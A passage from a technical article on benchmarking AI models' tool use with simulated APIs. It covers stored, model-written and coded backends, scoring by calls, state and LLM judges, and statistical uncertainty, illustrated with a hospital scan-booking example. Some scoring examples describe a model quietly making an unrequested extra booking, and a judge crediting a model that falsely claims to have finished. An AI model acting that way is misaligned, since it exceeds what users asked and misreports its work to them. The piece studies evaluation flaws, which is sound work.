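### Settling the answers and checking them

The evaluator can now write three kinds of task for the hospital:

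| Task | Request | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | "What is the latest final potassium result for patient P204417?" | A call to `findLabResults` for that patient and test, and the answer 4.1 mmol/L |
| Ambiguous | "Has Maria Keller's potassium gone up?" | A call to `findPatient`, then a question about which Maria Keller the user means |
| Impossible | "Order another potassium test for P204417 this evening." | An explanation that the available tools can't order tests |

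The ambiguous task is the hardest to grade. A capable model might look up both patients, see that only one is still in hospital and answer about her. The evaluator has to decide whether to accept that answer, preferably after asking a nurse. In a test like AutomationBench, where the model gets one instruction and can't ask questions, the data would have to be enough to identify the right patient.

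In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give six criteria for a good task. The request should include the necessary details, make sense as a whole and be possible with the tools. The reference calls should have the right arguments, cover the whole request and include nothing unnecessary. In one faulty example, the request is for the weather at "a specific location", but the reference call looks up San Francisco. A model that correctly asked which location the user meant would lose credit.

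Faults like this were very common in early training data. Using the six criteria, ChatGPT found at least one fault in 84% of ToolBench's training examples and 44.8% of those from *ToolAlpaca*. Iskander and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones on 50 examples from each collection. Adjusting for the false alarms and missed faults in those samples lowers the figures to about 79% and 37%. Models have improved since then, but these results show why generated reference answers need checking.

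Automatic checks find only some of the faults. Maninger and colleagues ran a program that compared each reference answer with the specification, and it caught 9 faulty tasks out of 395. They then read all the tasks and corrected 58, or about 15%. Many projects have too many tasks for people to read them all. Shepard and Salimans inspected only samples of their more than 1,200 tasks and say some errors may remain.

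### Faults that checking can miss

A correct task can still be easier than the real work. In the CallNavi sample, the request for `getAccountBalance` is "What is the balance for the account with ID 987654?" A system could choose the right tool by matching the words "balance" and "account", and the request also labels 987654 as the account ID. A customer might just ask, "How much have I got left?" The shortened requests of Lee and colleagues have a milder version of this fault, because they still name the application that holds the answer. An evaluator can measure how much such clues help by giving the tools meaningless names, keeping their descriptions and running the test again.

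Another risk arises when one model writes both the specifications and the tasks. Castellani and colleagues generated everything with one model, gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues used a separate model for the specifications, but GLM-4.7 wrote, judged and rewrote the tasks. As with the weather tasks, requests written this way may repeat words from the tools' descriptions and be unusually easy for models from the same family. Shepard and Salimans reduced this risk by using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though they tested models from the same three companies. Researchers could check for this effect directly by having two models each write half the tasks and seeing whether each does better on its own half.

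Generated tasks also tend to avoid awkward arguments. Maninger and colleagues noticed that Gemini rarely used optional parameters and often filled in placeholders instead of realistic values, as in a task that asks for a new calendar called "Example Calendar". They don't say how often this happened. In the hospital example, if no request depends on `status`, the test can't show that a model overlooks preliminary results.

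Greenstein and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in wording and argument values. A model that needs a stock symbol for a task will keep choosing well-known ones such as AAPL, so the test doesn't show how a system handles obscure companies. The problem also affects the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test curated by people, which was markedly less varied than the 1,793 examples Greenstein and colleagues generated with a method that rewards variety. Models trained on their examples also scored about 7 percentage points higher on that leaderboard than models trained on equally large samples from two earlier collections. This suggests that variety matters for learning but doesn't show how much a lack of variety distorts a test score.

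Invented specifications are usually tidier than real ones. Slack's real specification is more than 20,000 lines long. Maninger and colleagues found and corrected several errors in the real specifications they used. They also found some rules that appeared only in the prose description of a parameter, where their automatic checks couldn't detect violations. By contrast, Lee and colleagues prompted the model to use the same conventions for logins, page numbers and parameter order in every application. Castellani and colleagues remove tools that their simulator handles badly, often because the specification doesn't cover some situation. This makes the simulation more reliable but removes the kind of vague documentation that programmers often have to work with.

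An outsider imitating the hospital's system would probably give potassium a single code, but the real system might have three, one for each analyser. The laboratory might have stopped using one of them years ago and mention it only in a manual.

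## What replies when the model makes a call?

The hospital's laboratory tools only read data. Suppose the evaluator also wants to imitate the system in which staff book scans, and adds two operations, `createBooking` and `listBookings`. A user asks the model to book Maria Keller on scanner MRI-2 at 10:00 on 8 December and then list that day's bookings. The scanner already has one booking, at 9:00. The model makes two calls:

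```
createBooking  {"patient_id": "P204417", "scanner": "MRI-2", "start": "2026-12-08T10:00"}
listBookings   {"scanner": "MRI-2", "date": "2026-12-08"}
```

The real system would confirm the first call and return two bookings for the second, at 9:00 and 10:00. Whether an imitation does the same depends on its backend.

### Stored replies

The simplest working backend is a table of recorded calls and replies. The virtual API server in StableToolBench (Guo et al., 2024) looks up each call by its category, tool, operation name and arguments, and returns the recorded reply if all four match. In the hospital example, the first call would get a confirmation if the hospital's recordings included a booking for the same patient, scanner and time.

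Stored replies can be wrong once a call has changed the data. A request for the bookings on 8 December looks the same before and after the model adds a booking, so the table has only one reply for it. If that reply dates from before the new booking, it lists only the earlier entry, and the model may treat its booking as failed and book again. The evaluator could also match on the earlier calls, but would then need a recording for every order in which a model might make them. Stored replies therefore work best for services that only supply data, such as a weather archive.

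Matching can also fail when models write the same argument in slightly different ways. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test in which models plan trips for several people, reports such misses for arguments like "Beijing".

Calls are more likely to have no matching recording when tasks leave the model more freedom. In *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs that fail without reporting an error, models made 815 calls, but only 44 were distinct. Guo and colleagues' tasks were much more open. Their first table, which held the recordings from ToolBench's own data, covered about 12% of calls. A version with 151,152 recordings covered about 35%, and the final one, with 164,980, covered between 76% and 97%, depending on the model and its search method. The large increase from the last 13,828 recordings suggests that many of them came from similar runs on the same tasks, so the table might cover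 far fewer of an unfamiliar model's calls.

An evaluator must also decide what to do with a valid call that nobody recorded. *Firefly* (2026), a system that generates training data from real APIs, retrieves the most similar recordings and has a language model compare them with the new call. If the difference is trivial, such as a plural search term, the language model returns the recorded reply unchanged. If the call differs in meaning from every recording, the language model returns an error. Of the replies that reached the models, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones.

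This rule limits invention, but a model gets an error when it takes a sensible route nobody recorded, just as if it had made a mistake. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from the reference calls. Most were probably mistakes, but some may have been good calls that the recordings didn't cover.

When a call has no recorded reply, *GroupTravelBench* has a language model write one, using the eight most similar recordings as a guide. It keeps these replies out of the main table and logs those calls so researchers can later send them to the real service.

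Unlike *GroupTravelBench*, Guo and colleagues' system saves every new reply in its main table, whether it came from the live service or GPT-4. About 83% of the final table came from their own experiments, so GPT-4 presumably wrote some of those replies, but Guo and colleagues don't say how many.

This arrangement made the scores much steadier. Guo and colleagues repeated the test in which disabling working tools had lowered the scores, but this time the virtual server sent every call to a disabled tool straight to GPT-4. They tested four OpenAI models, each with two methods of searching for a solution. With half the tools disabled, none of the eight scores changed by more than 2 percentage points.

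The steady scores don't show that GPT-4's replies were accurate. Its instructions were to leave the error field empty and write 100 to 200 words with "practical content", so a disabled tool would nearly always return something that looked useful. GPT-4 also judged the answers. Most of ToolBench's APIs were already failing when the test began, so even the scores from before any tools were disabled probably depended partly on simulated replies.

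Researchers can't record a service's replies if they never had access to it. If the service is a hospital's booking system, for example, an employee could record the replies, or the hospital could release old logs. Otherwise, the researchers have to program their own version of the service or have a language model write the replies.

### Replies written by a model

Tang and colleagues used a single prompt to simulate tools for ToolAlpaca in 2023. Software first checks the call's format and parameters. ChatGPT then receives the API's name, its specification and the request, and writes a status code, a reply and a brief explanation. Its instructions are to use realistic data, return errors where appropriate, and return at least three items if the request sets no limit on length.

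ChatGPT would probably confirm Maria Keller's scan, but the prompt contains no earlier calls, so ChatGPT would have no record of the booking when the second call arrived. It would invent three or more bookings and include hers only by coincidence. The rule about three items makes this worse, since the correct list has two.

In a sample of 100 examples, a human annotator judged 92% of the simulated replies effective. But the examples in the full collection average only 1.66 steps, so most had few replies that could contradict each other.

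*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes invented records as the main failure of simulators that rely on a prompt alone. Once a simulator invents an account or a payment, later replies build on it. The paper's remedy is to give the simulator an explicit record of the service's state. After the start, only a call with permission to change data can add facts to that record.

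*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a short written summary for the same purpose. If the summary lists three apples in a shopping cart and a call removes one, a language model changes the number to two. The next reply takes the new number into account.

Castellani and colleagues call this information *metadata*. Their simulator, part of the SynthTools project, handles each call in two stages:

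1. **Validation.** A program checks the tool's name, the required parameters and their types. A language model then checks rules that are harder to program, and looks for conflicts between the call and the metadata. If it finds a problem, the simulator returns an error.
2. **Reply.** If the call concerns something in the metadata, the language model works out the reply from it. Otherwise it invents a realistic one.

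With the 9:00 booking in the metadata, the simulator can determine that MRI-2 is free at 10:00. The new booking must then go into the metadata too, or the list will still contain only the 9:00 booking. Castellani and colleagues update the metadata this way after each successful step when they generate tasks.

A request about MRI-3, which isn't in the metadata, is harder to answer. The scanner might not exist, it might have no bookings, or the simulator might be expected to invent bookings for it.

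Castellani and colleagues measured the simulator's accuracy by comparing it with 20 tools from ACEBench, a test whose tools are ordinary code. The replies matched in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most mismatches occurred because the simulator and the coded tools ran their checks in different orders, such as verifying the user's login before or after the parameters.

They also had a language model look for mistakes in replies from their own tools:

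| Mistake | Share of mistakes | What it could look like for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a valid call | 58.3% | An error because MRI-2 is "unavailable" at 10:00, when it is free |
| Correct status, wrong content | 31.5% | A confirmation for the wrong time |
| Accepting an invalid call | 10.0% | A confirmation for 9:00, when the scanner is busy |

The overall rate of mistakes is less clear. The number of mistakes per tool implies that about 94% of replies were correct, but a breakdown by type of call gives 86.2%, and Castellani and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the breakdown, the simulator did best on calls with missing or mistyped parameters (95.9%), which a program mostly handles. It did worst on fully valid calls (82.5%), mainly because some specifications didn't cover the situation.

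Castellani and colleagues are content that false rejections are the most common mistake. When they generate training data, they can retry after a false rejection, but a false acceptance would put a bad example into the data. In an evaluation, though, a false rejection may lead the model under test to give up on a task it was doing correctly, and the evaluator may count that as the model's failure.

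Code can make the validation of calls more consistent. Lee and colleagues have a program check every call for unknown, missing or mistyped parameters and for values outside the permitted range. If a check fails, the program returns an error without using a language model, so the same faulty call always gets the same message.

But a program can enforce only the rules that the specification states formally. In Zhang and colleagues' test, rule checks caught every violation of those rules. Language models were left to catch the other errors, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool needs the stock symbol AAPL, and they caught only 63–71% of them. The models were GPT-4o and two smaller ones, so current models would probably catch more.

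Simulators have the most trouble with calls that change data. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full state of a coded service, the code for one tool and a call to it. The models had to predict the reply and the new state. They correctly predicted no change at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but got the new state exactly right in only 10–23% of cases when it changed something. On calls that made five changes, no model got more than 4% right.

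Booking a scan could easily make that many changes. The system might add the appointment, block the time slot, reduce the day's remaining capacity, notify the ward and write to a log. The simulating models often missed such side effects even when they wrote the correct reply. A model under test would then see a normal confirmation and run into the error several calls later.

These results probably understate how well simulators can perform. Liu, Hui and colleagues ran the main test with the models' extended reasoning turned off. They also required an exact match, even though some of the values were timestamps that the code takes from the clock, which no model could predict.

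Replies from a language model also vary from run to run. When Guo and colleagues changed the version of GPT-4 that wrote the replies and how much randomness it used, scores moved by up to 4.1 points, more than they moved when half the tools were disabled.

*SEAL* (Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2024) reduced this variation by having GPT-4 simulate every reply and storing the results. A repeated call then gets the same reply, but any fact GPT-4 invented becomes a permanent part of the test. If the software matches calls only by operation and arguments, the list of bookings again can't change.

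### Coded services

A coded service keeps its data in a database or a similar structure and runs ordinary code for each operation. A small version of the scan service could look like this:

```python
def createBooking(patient_id, scanner, start):
    if patient_id not in patients:
        return {"error": "unknown patient"}
    if scanner not in scanners:
        return {"error": "unknown scanner"}
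    if start < clock.now():
        return {"error": "start time is in the past"}
    if (scanner, start) in bookings:
        return {"error": "slot already taken"}
    bookings[(scanner, start)] = patient_id
    return {"status": "confirmed"}

def listBookings(scanner, date):
    return sorted((start, patient)
                  for (s, start), patient in bookings.items()
                  if s == scanner and start.startswith(date))
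```

The first call adds the 10:00 booking, and the second returns both bookings. If the model tries to book 9:00 instead, it gets the same error every time.

In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built ten services of this kind for PTC-Bench, a test with 240 tasks. The services imitate products such as Google Maps, Uber, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. Each task has its own starting data, averaging 244 items in the 100 main tasks. Some operations search the data, and others book tables, edit playlists or send payments.

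The same starting data and calls always produce the same replies, so differences between runs come from the model under test. The standard deviation across three runs averaged less than 2 points.

This also allows fair comparisons between harnesses. GPT-5.4 passed 18.6% of the tasks when it made one call at a time and 80.0% with I-PTC, a harness in which the model writes programs that make the calls and can reuse their results later. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate rose from 61.8% to 82.9%.

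Code also lets evaluators control conditions that vary in a live service. The most basic is the starting data, which they must reset before each attempt. Otherwise Maria Keller's booking from the previous attempt would still fill the slot, and the correct call would fail. Zhang and colleagues start every retry from the same saved copy of the state.

Evaluators should also have the service and the model work from the same invented date. Otherwise, if a user asks for a scan "next Tuesday", the correct date depends on the day of the test. Time zones can cause similar confusion. Two of PTC-Bench's creators reviewed every task, partly to make sure that no answer depended on an unstated time zone.

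**Access rights** determine what each user may do. A receptionist might be able to book a scan but not read the result. If the virtual API doesn't check these rights, a model can complete tasks that the real system would refuse. The order of the checks matters too. A hospital may want its system to check permission before looking up the patient, so that an unauthorised user can't find out who is being treated there.

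**Rate limits** restrict how many calls a user can make in a given time. A service normally rejects excess calls with status code 429, but *SilentProbe* found a vendor that returns a bare 400, the usual code for a faulty request. The researchers therefore waited four seconds between calls and repeated each rejected one, since a call that came too soon should succeed on the second try, while a faulty one would fail again. An outsider imitating this vendor's API would probably use 429, which would make the imitation's errors easier to understand than the real ones.

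The wording of error messages has a similar effect. "Slot already taken" gives a model enough information to try another time, while a bare error code does not.

### Making a service fail on purpose

Real services sometimes fail for no reason that the caller can see. Mao and colleagues imitate this in 70 of their tasks with a setting that specifies which call should fail:

```json
{"VenmoAPI": {"get_transaction_history": 1}}
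```

Here the first request for the payment history returns an internal error, and the next one succeeds. The model gets no warning in the prompt or the documentation. Because the error always comes at the same point, every model faces the same difficulty, which wouldn't be true of random failures.

With I-PTC, GPT-5.4 passed 85.7% of these 70 tasks and 71.0% of the main ones. One brief failure therefore seems to be a fairly small obstacle, although the two sets contain different tasks. Rerunning the 70 tasks without the failures would show how much the failures affect the pass rate.

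Mao and colleagues deliberately leave out permanent failures. Another case worth testing is a service that saves a booking but then returns an error. A model that retries without checking could book the patient twice, so it should first list the bookings to see whether the original request worked.

### Choosing a backend

| | Stored replies | Replies written by a model | Coded service |
|---|---|---|---|
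| Repeatability | High, as long as calls match a recording | Low, unless the evaluator stores the replies | High, if every attempt starts from the same state |
| Cost | Low once the recordings exist | Little work to set up, but a charge for each reply | Most work to build, but very cheap to run |
| Coverage | Recorded calls, mostly ones that only read data | Almost any call, with some mistakes | Only the operations and rules that someone programmed |
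| Access to the live service | Essential | Not essential, but real examples help | Not essential, but without it some rules are guesses |

Testing with real APIs can cost little if access is available. The whole *SilentProbe* study cost less than $8, including both the real APIs and the models. Simulated tools don't need that access, but checking them takes work. Castellani and colleagues used about 977,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each set of 10 to 14 tools, 97% of them to test the tools and remove unreliable ones.

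Programming the 73 APIs in API-Bank by hand took 98 person-days. Language models can now write much of the code, so coded services take much less work to build. But some tools are still hard to program, such as one from Castellani and colleagues that rates the lighting and background of product photos. A language model can write a plausible rating without seeing the photo, whereas a coded version would need real image analysis or a prepared rating for every picture.

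Writing code faster doesn't give an outsider more information about a closed service. A language model could write the scan service in minutes, but the outsider would still have to guess how long the hospital allows for each scan, whether an emergency patient can take someone else's slot, and what the system does with the displaced booking.

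## How is a call judged right or wrong?

Suppose a nurse asks a model to book Maria Keller from ward 3 on scanner MRI-2 at 10:00 on 8 December, and to say how many bookings the scanner will then have that day. The evaluator's reference solution has three calls:

```
findPatient    {"name": "Maria Keller", "ward": 3}
createBooking  {"patient_id": "P204417", "scanner": "MRI-2", "start": "2026-12-08T10:00"}
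listBookings   {"scanner": "MRI-2", "date": "2026-12-08"}
```

Afterwards the database should contain the old booking at 9:00 and a new one at 10:00 for patient P204417, so the correct answer is two. Three models attempt the task, and all of them answer "two":

- **Checks first:** The model lists the day's bookings before it books, sees only the one at 9:00, books 10:00 and adds one to the count.
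- **Extra booking:** The model makes the three reference calls but also books MRI-3 at 11:00 as a backup, which it doesn't mention.
- **Wrong patient:** The model searches without the ward number, finds two Maria Kellers and books the one who went home last week.

The hospital would accept the first attempt and reject the other two. A test may not, depending on how it scores them:

| What the evaluator compares | Checks first | Extra booking | Wrong patient |
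|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the tools used | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names and arguments, in any order | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Exact sequence of calls | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Final state: is there a 10:00 booking for P204417? | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Final state: the whole database | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Final answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LLM judge that sees only the answer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
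| LLM judge that sees the calls and replies | Probably pass | Depends on its instructions | Probably fail |

Two of the methods agree with the hospital on all three attempts, but they can wrongly fail others. Matching calls in any order would fail a model that listed the bookings a second time to check them, and comparing the whole database would fail a model that added a harmless note to the booking.

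How much of the real API is imitated limits how calls can be judged. An evaluator with only a specification can score only the calls themselves. Without real replies, the reference for a chain of calls needs placeholders for values, such as P204417, that would come from earlier replies.

| Level of imitation | What the evaluator can score |
|---|---|
| Specification only | The calls |
| Stored replies | The calls and the final answer |
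| Replies written by a model | The calls and the final answer, which the evaluator must compare with that run's replies; also the state, if the simulator records it |
| Coded service with state | The calls, the final answer and the final state |

### Comparing parsed calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the best-known test that matches calls, compares them as *abstract syntax trees*, which represent the structure of code without its spacing and punctuation (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In one item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a die lands on six 60% of the time, and the user wants the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A plain text comparison would reject the same call with `p` first, but a program that compares the parsed calls can match each argument by name. It then checks the function's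 name and the arguments' types and values. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains that when a task needs several calls, all of them must match.

This method suits closed services because it doesn't need a working API. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, chose it because their queries involved thousands of tools, many of them private. But the leaderboard's checker rejected so many valid calls in other datasets that they wrote their own. They ran both checkers on GPT-5.3-chat's responses to 155,611 queries. On the leaderboard's own tasks, its checker accepted 84% of the responses and the new one accepted 87%. On the four other datasets, the leaderboard's checker accepted 0% to 60%, and the new one accepted 53% to 88%.

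Agarwal and colleagues trace the wrongful rejections to five causes:

- The checker rejects a list whose items are in a different order, even when the order doesn't matter.
- It treats every argument in the reference as required. In the hospital example, it would reject a call to `findLabResults` that left out `status`, although the default is the value the user wants.
- It is too strict about capital letters, punctuation and date formats.
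- It can't compare arguments that contain further named arguments.
- It can misread a list of lists, which may mean either several acceptable values or one nested value.

The new checker may be too lenient in places. It accepts a phrase if a small language model scores it as close enough in meaning to the reference, and "move from ward 3 to ward 5" could score as very close to "move from ward 5 to ward 3". Anyone who reuses a checker for a new virtual API should therefore read samples of both the calls it accepts and the calls it rejects.

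### Allowing for several routes

The strictest method is to require an exact sequence of calls, but this fails any model that finds another valid solution. One remedy is to list several correct solutions and keep the best match, as *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) does for the choice of tools. But someone has to think of all the solutions in advance.

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) judges a model's attempt against a list of events instead of a full solution. *Milestones* are events that must happen, some of them in a fixed order, and *minefields* are events that must not. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The model must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, before it sends the message. Each milestone gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the attempt matches it, and the attempt's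 score is the average. If the model triggers a minefield, the attempt scores zero.

For the hospital task, the milestones could be finding P204417 and then creating the 10:00 booking. Any other new booking would be a minefield. This would give the correct verdict on all three attempts, and listing the bookings any number of times would not change it.

### Precision, recall and repeated success

A pass or a fail hides how close an attempt came. Many evaluators therefore also count the calls that match the reference:

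```
precision = matched calls / calls the model made
recall    = matched calls / calls in the reference
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Low precision means the model made unnecessary or wrong calls, and low recall means it missed necessary ones. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The attempt with the extra booking has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. The attempt with the wrong patient has only one matching call, the list of bookings, so all three measures are 1/3.

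*Tool-selection* precision and recall use the same formulas but count tools instead of calls. *ToolSearcher* (2026), for example, measures what share of the selected tools are relevant and what share of the relevant tools the model selected. All three hospital attempts get perfect scores on both measures, even though one books the wrong patient.

The results also depend on conventions that papers often leave in an appendix. To avoid dividing by zero, *ARCHER* (2026) divides by one when a model makes no calls, so a model that correctly makes no calls gets a precision of zero. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) leaves a measure unscored when there is nothing to measure. *M^3-Bench* (2025) adds up the calls from all tasks before dividing, which gives long tasks more weight. If a model makes one correct call in one task and nine wrong calls in another, its precision is 10% by this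 method but 50% if the precisions of the two tasks are averaged.

Errors can also arise when a program pairs the model's calls with the reference calls. Suppose one reference call accepts either MRI-2 or MRI-3, another accepts only MRI-2, and the model calls both scanners. A program that takes the first available match may pair the model's MRI-2 call with the reference call that accepts either scanner, leaving the MRI-3 call unmatched. Arora and colleagues found that three widely used tools, including the Berkeley leaderboard's, pair calls this way. They instead use an algorithm that finds the largest possible number of pairs.

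Two other measures apply to whole tasks:

```
task success = tasks passed / tasks attempted
pass^k       = average over all tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

The measure pass^k estimates how often a model would succeed in all of *k* runs of a task. Arora and colleagues credit it to τ-bench, a test in which models serve the customers of an airline and a shop. If a model passes *c* of *n* runs, pass^k is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For example, if a model passes 7 of 8 runs, 35 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so pass^4 is 50%.

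Average success is a poor measure of this kind of reliability. A model that averages 75% may always pass three quarters of the tasks and never pass the rest, so its pass^4 is also 75%. If it instead has a 75% chance of passing each task, its pass^4 is only about 32%.

### Valid calls and unfinished tasks

A service can accept a call that does nothing useful for the user. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 206 tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1,170 calls, 99.7% of them without an API error, but passed only 69 tasks (33.5%). This was the best result of the eight, and GPT-5's 20.9% was the worst. Sonnet called at least one tool in 130 of its 137 failed tasks, while GPT-5 failed 71 tasks without calling any. Newer models would probably do better.

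In EmailBench, programs check the final data and the text of the answer, and an LLM judge scores the rest. A task passes if the combined score is at least 0.5 and no check marked as critical fails. In one task, the model had to sort unread email into folders in a set order. It created the same three folders twice and ran out of steps before it finished. The attempt still passed all six programmed checks and failed only on the judge's critical check.

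Some of the failures may come from flaws in the test. Searches always return the original mailbox, so a model that moves a message and then checks its work sees no change. Singh and colleagues also flagged 54 tasks that needed missing tools or concerned a user whose data the models didn't have. Sonnet passed 48.1% of these doubtful tasks and 28.3% of the others, though one would expect the doubtful tasks to be harder. The judge was the only grader for 43% of the doubtful tasks, against 13% of the others, so it may have accepted plausible answers to tasks that no model could complete. Singh and colleagues did not check the judge's verdicts against people's.

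### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help evaluators find such faults. It requires a test to have *task validity*, meaning that a model can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and *outcome validity*, meaning that the scoring passes an attempt only if the model has completed the task. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, seven lacked task validity and seven lacked outcome validity.

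In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. A model that correctly refuses leaves the database unchanged, but so does one that does nothing. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Tests of whether a model correctly avoids calling a tool have the same weakness. The Berkeley leaderboard checks only that the model made no call, so a model that fails to respond can do well, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns.

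Evaluators can easily detect this fault by running an agent that does nothing and reporting its score alongside those of the other agents. They can also require agents to give the correct reason when they refuse, as in the hospital's impossible task.

Some of the tests that Zhu and colleagues examined have since changed, with mixed results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major faults and five minor ones in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. The audit involved reading the tasks but not running them. *SALUS* (2026) reports more errors in BIRD, the collection of database questions behind Live API-Bench. It found them in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks, 47 of which BIRD's developers left unchanged in their November 2025 update. Some of Live API-Bench's reference answers are therefore probably wrong, even though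 every query runs.

### Side effects and harmless differences

For tasks that change data, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the data that should stay the same as well as the data that should change. Otherwise, the check would miss the extra booking on MRI-3. But a stricter comparison also marks more correct attempts as wrong.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full records of 496 attempts at four tests. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 attempts (18.5%). The disagreement rate was 9.8% for τ²-Bench, 13.5% for MCP-Atlas, 20% for the Berkeley leaderboard and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench.

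In longer conversations, the Berkeley leaderboard compares the simulated data with a reference after each turn. In one set of 50 such tasks, 20 of the 25 failures were mismatches in the data. In some of these, the model had left out a required action, but in others it had only used different punctuation or changed a field irrelevant to the request.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also describe a false failure in τ²-Bench. A customer cancelled two flights and wanted the total cost of the remaining ones, which was $402 + $306 = $708. The model made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct state and answered $708. It failed because the scoring program searched the answer for "1628", the total including the cancelled flights. In a false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the model transferred the customer to a human without attempting the return. The model passed because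 the database was unchanged, which matched the reference.

There are reasons to treat the 18.5% with caution. Some of the audit's authors work for CoreThink AI, and the paper introduces a competing test, Tool-Veritas, with a reported 95.5% agreement with experts. The audit also lists the flight example under retail tasks. *Forethought* (2026) describes what may be the same review, with three annotators and about 89 hours of work, and does not claim that the annotators were independent of the system it was evaluating. The flight example is still persuasive because anyone can check the sum.

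*Forethought* gives a sensible rule for deciding which failures to overturn. An attempt deserves credit if it reaches the same state as the reference by another valid route, differs only in formatting, or includes preparation that the reference left out. It still fails if the model took an unrequested action that changed the data. To apply this rule automatically, an evaluator can sort the database fields into those that must have a certain value, those that must not change and those that don't matter. In the hospital task, the new booking must have the right patient, scanner and time, everyone else's bookings must stay the same, and the wording of a note doesn't matter.

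### Checking an LLM judge against people

A judge can accept unexpected routes and assess answers that no program can score, but it may give credit to a model that falsely claims to have finished. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a judge's accuracy, its consistency with itself and its agreement with people before relying on it.

The evaluator draws one random sample of attempts that the judge passed and another of those it failed. At least two people who know the field grade them, seeing the full record of calls and replies but not the judge's verdicts. How often the graders agree with each other also matters, because no judge can be right about a question that has no settled answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected test of data processing, had experts review 30 disputed reference answers, and on average two experts agreed only 57.8% of the time. The developers removed those items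 for this reason.

The overall rate of agreement between judge and people can mislead. If a model fails 90% of its tasks, a judge that fails everything agrees with people 90% of the time. It is more informative to report what share of good attempts the judge passes (*t*) and what share of bad ones (*f*). To estimate these shares, the evaluator must weight the two samples by how often the judge gave each verdict. If the judge passes a share *s* of all attempts, the corrected success rate is:

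```
(s − f) / (t − f)
```

For example, if a judge passes half of all attempts, including 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, the true success rate is about 43%. This correction adds uncertainty because the judge's pass rates are estimates. If the 20% comes from 100 bad attempts, its 95% interval is about 13% to 29%, so the corrected rate could be from 34% to 48%, even if the 90% is exact.

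These shares may also differ between models. In EmailBench, the judge used the same model endpoint as GPT-5, so it might have favoured GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 still came last. Evaluators should therefore check a sample from each model they compare.

Researchers can measure a judge's consistency by having it grade the same records several times. LiveMCPBench's default scorer would probably be inconsistent, because it uses a language model to write new grading criteria for every run. Writing the criteria once and reusing them would remove that source of variation.

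Programs can do part of the judge's work. In Tool-Veritas, they first check whether the required changes happened, and the judge scores only qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't pass an attempt that failed a programmed check. The test's results differed from the experts' verdicts in 19 of 420 attempts, each time because the test was too strict.

### Uncertainty over tasks and runs

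A score would change if the evaluator had written other tasks, and it would also change if the same models attempted the same tasks again. Running each task several times reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. For *N* independent tasks with *R* runs each, the standard error of the average score is:

```
√( (variance between tasks + variance between runs / R) / N )
```

Suppose a model passes 60% of 100 tasks, and half the variance comes from differences between tasks. The standard error is 4.9 points with one run of each task and 3.9 points with four. It can't fall below 3.5 points however often the evaluator repeats the tasks. Running 400 tasks once each would lower it to 2.4 points, with the same number of runs as repeating 100 tasks four times.

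The evaluator can average each task's runs, then calculate the standard error from those averages. As with the weather test, it is better to compare two models task by task and to count tasks that share an API or a scenario as one group.

EmailBench has only one run per model. Sonnet's 33.5% has a 95% interval of about 27% to 40%, but one run isn't enough to tell how much of that range comes from the choice of tasks. The interval also doesn't account for anything that affects a whole run, such as a slow server or a change in the judge.

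Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with one model, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, but it would be at most about 4.7 if the tasks passed or failed independently of each other. Something may therefore have raised or lowered the scores of whole runs, although 23 runs are too few to be sure. Both the model and the judge contribute to the variation, and nobody has measured their contributions separately. With this much variation, two single runs of the same model could easily differ by 10 points, and one model would have to lead another by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

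## How closely do simulated APIs match the real ones?

Even when a model's attempt is scored correctly, the result applies to the live service only if the virtual API behaves like it. How closely the two match is the virtual API's *fidelity*. Measuring fidelity requires comparing replies from both, so most of the evidence comes from open services or from researchers who had accounts on closed ones.

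### Five measures of fidelity

Suppose a model asks the hospital's system to book patient P204417 on scanner MRI-2 at 10:00. An evaluator could compare the virtual API with the real system in five ways, listed here roughly from loosest to strictest:

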